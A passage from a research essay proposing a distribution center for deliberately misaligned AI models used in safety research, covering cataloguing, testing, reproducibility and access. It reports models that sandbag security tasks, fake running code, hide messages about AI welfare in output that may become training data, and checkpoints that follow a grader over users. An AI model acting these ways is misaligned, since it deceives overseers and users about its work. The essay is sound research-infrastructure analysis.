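| Model Organism Lottery, 2026 | OLMo 2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | 61, plus 96 distilled | Wang and colleagues |
| Medical biases, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | at least 163 | – |

The makers of the last two sets put them on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can post and download models. As with lab-to-lab exchange of flies, each group writes its own description and chooses its own tests. Many researchers train their own misaligned models instead of borrowing them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, studied four kinds of misaligned model, all trained for the paper.

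Makers are starting to check more than the planted behavior. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that deliberately miss hard security flaws but still find easy ones. On four standard benchmarks, the models' general abilities were close to the base model's. But some of the models wrote in their private reasoning that they were deliberately underperforming, which would make them unrealistically easy to catch for an auditor who could read that reasoning.

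### Checkpoints that stay inside companies

Researchers can avoid the problems of planted behavior by studying models that went wrong by themselves, as Kane and colleagues did with two open models. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen 3.6 35B sometimes pretends to have run code. Nobody is known to have planted either behavior. When the team trained only 5% of the adapter's parameters, Qwen learned to fake running code 64% as fully as when they trained all of them. The figure was zero for two behaviors that an extensive search had never found in Qwen, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

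More worrying behaviors may appear first in the strongest models, whose developers do not release the parameters. In July 2026 the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study of successive checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3 from a run without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then tested whose wishes the model followed. The checkpoints often did what the grader wanted, and later ones did so more often.

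This is better evidence about real misalignment than a planted quirk, because the tendency came from ordinary capability training. A series of checkpoints also shows when a behavior developed, which a single finished model can't show. But OpenAI has not published o3's parameters, so unless it agrees to give access, outside groups can repeat the method only on other models. They can't check the result or test rival explanations on the original ones.

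The nearest public substitute is a model like OLMo, whose developers publish its training data as well as its parameters. This let Szablewski and colleagues repeat part of its training with a quirk mixed in, but they warn that their one-billion-parameter version is probably too small for sophisticated misbehavior.

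## What a stock center for misaligned AI models would do

Research groups already share misaligned models without a distributor, and every copy is exact. A stock center would therefore spend little effort on copying. Most of its work would be choosing models, testing them and keeping good records of the results.

Some people in AI safety have informally suggested an organization that would build misaligned models, send them to other groups to practice on, and improve them in response. That goes further than Bloomington, which mostly takes in flies that other laboratories made. A distributor that also built models would get better at building them, but it would be evaluating its own work. The published proposals cover smaller parts of the job. Wang and colleagues propose a standard set of tests for new misaligned models. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ask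 researchers to report which program they used to run a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that developers of some risky models restrict downloads to researchers whose credentials they have checked.

### Choosing and numbering models

Bloomington turns away stocks that few people would order, because each stock costs about $60 a year to keep. If each of the 56 main AuditBench models is a 4-gigabyte adapter, the whole set takes up 224 gigabytes and, at two cents per gigabyte a month, costs about $54 a year to store, less than one fly stock. A distributor could keep every model it was offered, as an archive does, and be selective only about which ones to test.

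Bloomington's idea of a redundant stock would be misleading for AI models. The Center may discard an insertion if it has a better one in the same gene. But two models with the same behavior and different training recipes are both worth testing, because Szablewski and colleagues found that the recipe affects how easily tools can detect the behavior. A sensible distributor would start with the models that several groups already use, then look for behaviors for which it has only one recipe.

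Knowing why a model was made would also help borrowers. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed models. A worst-case model is designed to be harder to detect or correct than a real misaligned system. A natural model goes wrong after a realistic change to its training, and a constructed model is a direct attempt to build the system that researchers worry about. Commenters objected that the worst-case and constructed types overlap, since the makers of both train directly for the behavior. The types describe a purpose, so one model could fit two of them. They are still useful in a catalogue, because somebody who wants to learn how misalignment arises shouldn't borrow a model built to resist detection.

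Ward counts AuditBench as a worst-case set. A member of Arcadia Impact's alignment team, giving a personal opinion in *on model organisms 1*, compares the same models to mice bred to get a disease and doubts that they are much like a model that became deceptive by itself. The post proposes calling the AuditBench models "pathology models" or "trait models" and keeping "model organism" for normally trained models such as Google's Gemma. That would match the usage of fly geneticists, who call the species the model organism and a mutant line a stock.

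A stock center for models could easily use catalogue numbers like Bloomington's, and could make each number refer permanently to one exact set of files. A fly stock's number is less exact because the stock keeps it while its genes slowly change. On Hugging Face, the owner of a model can replace, rename or delete the files behind a name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 repositories were no longer accessible. These were only 0.2% of the total, but one of them could be a base model that many adapters need.

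Compressed or converted model files keep the original's name but can behave differently, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, so each version needs its own number. A distributor could assign the numbers and link each version to the original.

### Why the recipe can't replace the file

Fly geneticists can often rebuild a discarded insertion from its record. Three studies of fine-tuning on insecure computer code show that rebuilding a misaligned model from its recipe is less reliable. Betley and colleagues had released the code examples, and fine-tuning on them can cause emergent misalignment.

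*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 6,000 of these examples. The average alignment score an AI judge gave its answers fell from 83 to 66. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested the same base model with two random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices made in training). Neither seed produced a model significantly more misaligned than a version trained on secure code. The two studies used different comparisons, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a borrower who knew only the base model and the data could not have predicted both results. For Llama 3.1 70B, the extra misalignment was twice as large with one seed as with the other.

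DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even less consistent results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, it was the most strongly misaligned of 12 open models with both seeds. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the version fine-tuned on insecure code answered most ordinary questions with code. Only 18 of its 240 answers could be scored, and its coherence score fell from 96.0 to 7.4. Fine-tuning on secure code also reduced coherence, to 28.1, so the researchers dropped the model from their main analysis. Differences in training settings may well explain why the two papers' results differ, which is a good reason to store the full training recipe along with the model file.

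### What the record should contain

A stock center would need to measure more than how often a model shows its planted behavior. Wang and colleagues compared two models with the same false beliefs about baking cakes, each of which showed the beliefs 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, and the other repeated itself. A common tool for translating a model's internal activations into words produced words related to the false beliefs more often for the model that answered normally. A researcher who had borrowed the other model might have blamed the tool for the weaker result.

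Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports similar damage in public sets. The smaller Qwen version of the AuditBench model that defers to users wrote its reasoning in the proper format 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the base model. Several Qwen versions also leaked their training material. Without the standing instruction, the models trained on invented documents mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of 18,584 answers. In a sample of 300 of those answers, 41% had nothing to do with the question.

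One of AuditBench's makers replied that they had trained the Qwen versions without reasoning, in a new chat template (the layout that marks who is speaking), and that this probably explained the broken format. Another reader thought most of the evidence of damage was weak because, for example, a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. The template explanation seems right, but it doesn't account for the leaked text. A catalogue record listing the template and the known leaks would have let borrowers avoid the broken format and plan for the leaks.

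Wang and colleagues also recommend testing each model on matching prompts that lack the trigger, to check that it doesn't misbehave all the time. The record below includes such a test, but the model and all its results are invented.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Number | MM-0412 |
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a checksum for each file |
| Files | one adapter, scaling number, chat template, test prompts, saved test answers |
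| Recipe | 4,000 flattering conversations and 4,000 ordinary ones; data, code and random seed included |
| Type | constructed |
| Behavior | praises a business plan with a serious flaw if the user claims to have written it |
| Measured rate | 80 of 200 answers (40%; 95% interval 33% to 47%) |
| Same plans, but by a stranger | 8 of 200 answers (4%) |
| Base model on the same test | 18 of 200 answers (9%) |
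| Test conditions | 200 prompts, one answer each; no standing instruction; exact versions of the program and the AI judge |
| Known side effects | ordinary answers about a fifth shorter; general knowledge one point below the base model; denies flattering users when asked |
| Permitted use | research on detecting or correcting misaligned models; no use in products or to make training data for them |
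| Access | open download |
| Later tests | none yet |

This is much more than most fly donors supply, but nearly all of it comes from work the makers have to do anyway. The exceptions are the side effects and the comparison without the trigger, which a distributor could test itself, just as Bloomington's staff check a new stock's visible traits.

### Two meanings of "true to label"

A borrower may want to know whether a model is the file that its maker deposited, or whether it behaves as the record describes. For a fly stock, both questions take breeding or DNA tests. For a model, the borrower can check the first with a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from the whole contents of a file. Changing a single digit in the file gives a different code. The usual method, SHA-256, gives a code of 64 characters. If the borrower's code matches the one in the record, the files are the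 same for all practical purposes. Software can make this comparison automatically after every download.

A matching checksum doesn't show that the behavior will match. The maker could have uploaded the wrong file, which a test on deposit should reveal. The right file could also behave differently on another computer, because the program that runs a model can affect its answers. Pape and colleagues ran five models with five popular programs and a reference program, using the same parameters, prompts and hardware. On a set of school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 84.2% right with the reference program and 74.3% with Ollama. A small DeepSeek model fell from 78.5% to 61.9%. For three Qwen models, the best and worst programs were less than half a point apart.

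Safety-related behavior also varied, with the rate at which the DeepSeek model gave in to adversarial prompts differing by 8.9 points depending on the program. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing just one component inside a single program altered the text of the answers to between 39% and 55% of prompts. It also cites the survey by Pape and colleagues, which found that of the papers that ran language models locally and released no code, only about 36% named the program anywhere.

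The distributor has to repeat the behavior test whenever the usual software changes, because a model's behavior can change even though its file stays the same. Bloomington has the opposite problem, since its stocks change while a fly's genotype means the same thing in every laboratory.

### When a borrower gets a lower rate

Suppose that a laboratory borrows MM-0412 and finds flattery in 60 of 200 answers, or 30%, instead of 40%. The standard error of a measured rate *p* from *n* independent answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

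- on deposit: √(0.4 × 0.6/200) = 3.5 points, so the 95% interval is 40% ± 6.8 points
- at the borrowing laboratory: √(0.3 × 0.7/200) = 3.2 points, so the interval is 30% ± 6.4 points
- for the gap between them: √(3.5² + 3.2²) = 4.7 points

The gap of 10 points is about 2.1 standard errors. If the model's true rate were the same in both places, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 28 comparisons. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence of a difference. The two intervals overlap between 33% and 36%, but intervals can overlap even when the true rates differ, so the right test is of the gap itself.

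The choice of prompts can weaken that evidence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* collected eight answers to each of 168 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so a researcher learns less from eight of them than from answers to eight different prompts. If the correlation between answers to one prompt is *ρ* and each prompt gets *m* answers, *n* answers are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If the borrower wrote 25 prompts of its own, took eight answers to each, and *ρ* was 0.3, its 200 answers were equivalent to about 65 independent ones. The gap would then be only 1.5 standard errors. If the borrower used the 200 prompts in the record instead, the original calculation holds.

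The distributor should begin with the easiest checks. It can compare checksums for the adapter and the base model, then the scaling number, the chat template and the other settings. Next, each laboratory can use its own judge to grade the other's saved answers. If both judges find flattery in about 40% of the first set and 30% of the second, the judges aren't causing the difference.

If the gap is still unexplained, the distributor should do its own runs of the model, one with the original software and one with the borrower's, using the same prompts and judge for both. Each run should use 1,000 different prompts, with one answer per prompt, to keep the answers independent. The standard error of the gap would then fall to about 2.1 points, so a real gap of 10 points would be nearly five standard errors.

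| Original software | Borrower's software | Likely explanation | Change to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 40% | about 30% | the program affects the behavior | list both rates, each with its program |
| about 35% | about 35% | the first gap was mostly chance | replace 40% with the new rate |
| about 40% | about 40% | something else differed at the borrowing laboratory | add instructions for loading the model |
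| about 30% | about 30% | the test on deposit was too high, or the judge has changed | correct the rate and keep the old result with its date |

These results are a reason to date every measurement, but not to withdraw the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) also recommends dating measurements. Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they did a task, using about 20 prompts for most of them, and then resampled the prompts. The bottom model kept its rank in 99% of the resamples, but the middle four kept theirs in only 27% to 48%.

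Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a distributor retests 500 models and none has changed, about 23 will show a gap of at least two standard errors. A threshold of three standard errors would reduce this to one or two, but with 200 answers in each test the distributor would miss many real changes of less than about 14 points. It could instead use the lower threshold to choose models for a second, larger test, and change the record only if that test also shows a change.

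### Backup, pruning and support

Two institutions could each hold a full copy of the collection for very little money, whereas a second copy of Bloomington's flies would need close to a million vials a year. The distributor would also have to store the base models and the software that ran the original tests. Pape and colleagues found 200 programs and services for running language models, 44 of which had gone six months without an update by January 2026. A distributor can save a program with everything it needs to run, but even that may fail on hardware in use ten years later.

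The AI judge also needs a backup. Many researchers use a judge they can reach only through a company's website or programming interface, and companies withdraw old models. Sarkar could no longer repeat the ranking study because the provider had retired four of the eight models within ten weeks. A distributor should therefore prefer a judge whose parameters it can store, and keep all the answers so that a new judge can regrade them.

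Unlike the fly center, the distributor would never need to delete a model for lack of users, because old files cost almost nothing to keep. Researchers could therefore always repeat an experiment on the original file. But a long catalogue full of poor models would be hard to use, so staff should still mark some entries as superseded and say why.

User support is the part of Bloomington's work that carries over best to AI models. A model distributor would need people to investigate complaints, as Bloomington does, but it could automate most of the routine checks. Retesting 500 models with 200 answers each, at 300 tokens per answer, takes 30 million tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost $30, and grading the answers might cost another $30. The main expense would be paying someone who can work out why a result changed.

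### Who pays when copies are free

Bloomington's fee for each stock roughly matches the cost of filling the order. A model distributor would spend almost nothing on each additional download. Its costs would come from accepting models and responding to software changes and borrowers' problem reports.

Suppose the distributor spends $400,000 a year and 2,000 people download a model. A fee of $200 would cover the costs, but a student to whom the model is worth only $50 would not download it, and turning the student away would save nothing. The fee would also be easy to avoid, because one paid download could supply a whole field with perfect copies. A laboratory that buys a fly stock can share it too, but it has to feed the flies, and its copy drifts genetically. With fewer users, fewer people would also notice faults.

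A grant is the obvious way to fund the distributor, as it is for FlyBase's free pages, but FlyBase's near closure is a reason to have several sponsors, such as governments, foundations and AI companies. The distributor could also charge makers a deposit fee, which they could include in their grant applications. Makers would then pay the costs their deposits create, but the fee would discourage deposits, since makers can already post their models on Hugging Face for free. A fee per use makes sense only if the distributor runs the model on its own computers, because then each use costs it money.

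### Whether public websites are enough

Hugging Face already stores misaligned models for free, keeps a history of changes to each one, and gives makers a page to describe them. Researchers have found and reused models there without any help. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face also scans files for malware and accidentally published passwords, and uses two outside scanning services. A new institution could spend a lot of money duplicating these services.

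The argument is right about storage and delivery, and a distributor should probably use Hugging Face for both, but it is weaker on records and testing. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a license. People who make misaligned models for research usually document them much better. But a malware scan doesn't test whether a model flatters people as often as its page claims, and the six AuditBench models that failed Kane and colleagues' screening are a reason to test such claims.

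A distributor could begin as a catalogue of test results for models that are already public. Drososhare failed partly because laboratories had to join and send in their lists before it was useful. A catalogue of public models wouldn't need the makers to take part, because anyone can download a model and test it.

### Tuning methods to a standard set

A second objection is that a popular collection could do harm by making everybody work on the same few artificial cases. Researchers would improve their tools until the tools did well on the collection, but the tools might then fail on a real misaligned model, much as TrojAI's detectors overfitted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark whose models were all trained with one method can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

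AuditBench may already be an example. Its best tool found the hidden behavior in 58.0% of attempts. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, a small team of independent researchers reported an average of 73% with a tool that has the model complete many short openings and picks out the completions that a trusted model rates least likely. These often contain leaked training material. The team says its tool leaves little room for improvement on the benchmark's models trained on invented documents. It also says future deceptive models would not leak this way, so high scores could mislead people about how well the tool works.

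The danger is real, but separate laboratories already face it because they reuse the few public sets. A distributor could reduce it by offering several recipes for every behavior and withholding some models. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models. Those 12 covered six of the 14 behaviors, so the other eight were a fairer test. In some of its alignment research, Anthropic similarly tunes methods on three to five benchmarks for each kind of failure and keeps other benchmarks out of the tuning.

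The distributor could also test tools on unpublished models, as NIST did for TrojAI. It would have to run other people's software and keep making new models, because each unpublished set becomes less useful as researchers learn from their scores. It could publish the old sets, which would give borrowers a steady supply of new models. None of this would make planted behaviors more natural, so researchers would still need models that became misaligned without being trained to.

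### Open, registered and hosted access

Some people would object to releasing these models at all. A model that deceives its users or sabotages code could help somebody do harm, and nobody can recall a file after release. Licenses offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Meta's open models were put to military uses that Meta's license prohibited. A borrower could also misuse a model by accident. One AuditBench model hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that the output will become training data, so a careless laboratory could train another model on them.

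For most existing sets, the best reply is that releasing them adds little danger. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one group removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200, and another did similar damage to a model using about a hundred examples. It is easier to make a harmful model from an open base model than by adapting a research model that flatters people or invents citations. This reply fails if the base model is much stronger than anything public, or if the training taught the model something dangerous, such as how to break into computer systems. A distributor could therefore choose the access level based on what the release would add to what people can already get.

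| | Open download | Registered download | Hosted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | anyone | people whose identity and purpose the distributor has checked | the same people, on the distributor's computers |
| What they can do | anything, including further training | anything, within an agreement | ask questions; more only if the distributor builds the tools |
| Main cost | no way to recall the model | staff time, delays and the loss of some researchers | computing for every use, and dependence on the host |
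| Protection | none after release | deters careless use; a copy can still leak | strongest, unless somebody steals the files |

Registration would resemble opening an account at Bloomington, with an added check on what the borrower intends to do. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that it is hard to decide which users are suitable, and that choosing them by priority fields may exclude people whose contributions nobody foresaw. For example, a rule requiring a university or company address might have excluded the team that reported 73% on AuditBench. A distributor could accept a published paper or a recommendation instead of an institutional address, but someone would have to read the applications.

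Hosted access rules out a lot of research. Minder and colleagues needed the activations of both the fine-tuned model and its base, and Kane and colleagues trained the models further. A distributor could offer both as services, but it would have to foresee each kind of experiment. Users also can't use a checksum to verify a hosted model, because they never receive the file. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studies how the same open model can differ between hosting companies, and describes earlier work that identifies the model a service is running by statistically comparing answers. That method would give users some protection against unannounced changes.

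Computing costs depend on how many models share a base. If the processors for a 70-billion-parameter model rent for $5 an hour, keeping one available all year costs about $44,000. All 56 main AuditBench models have the same base, so a host could load that base once and switch adapters for each user. Hosting 56 models with different bases would cost up to 56 times as much, unless users were willing to wait while the host loaded each one.

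Limits on access may also undermine the safety they are supposed to protect, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). For misaligned models, they would most likely shut out outside researchers who would test the claims of the companies and large laboratories. Anyone with bad intentions could still fine-tune an open model. According to the MAIAM paper, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open models, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act. Models have become much more capable since then, so that conclusion is a weak guide to the strongest ones today.

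Open download seems the right default for models built on modest base models with published training recipes. Registration would suit models that are unusually good at deceiving people or sabotaging code. Hosted access would be the most realistic way for outsiders to study checkpoints like those from OpenAI's o3 run. Few outsiders can examine them now, so even limited access would be an improvement if the host promised to keep them available for years.
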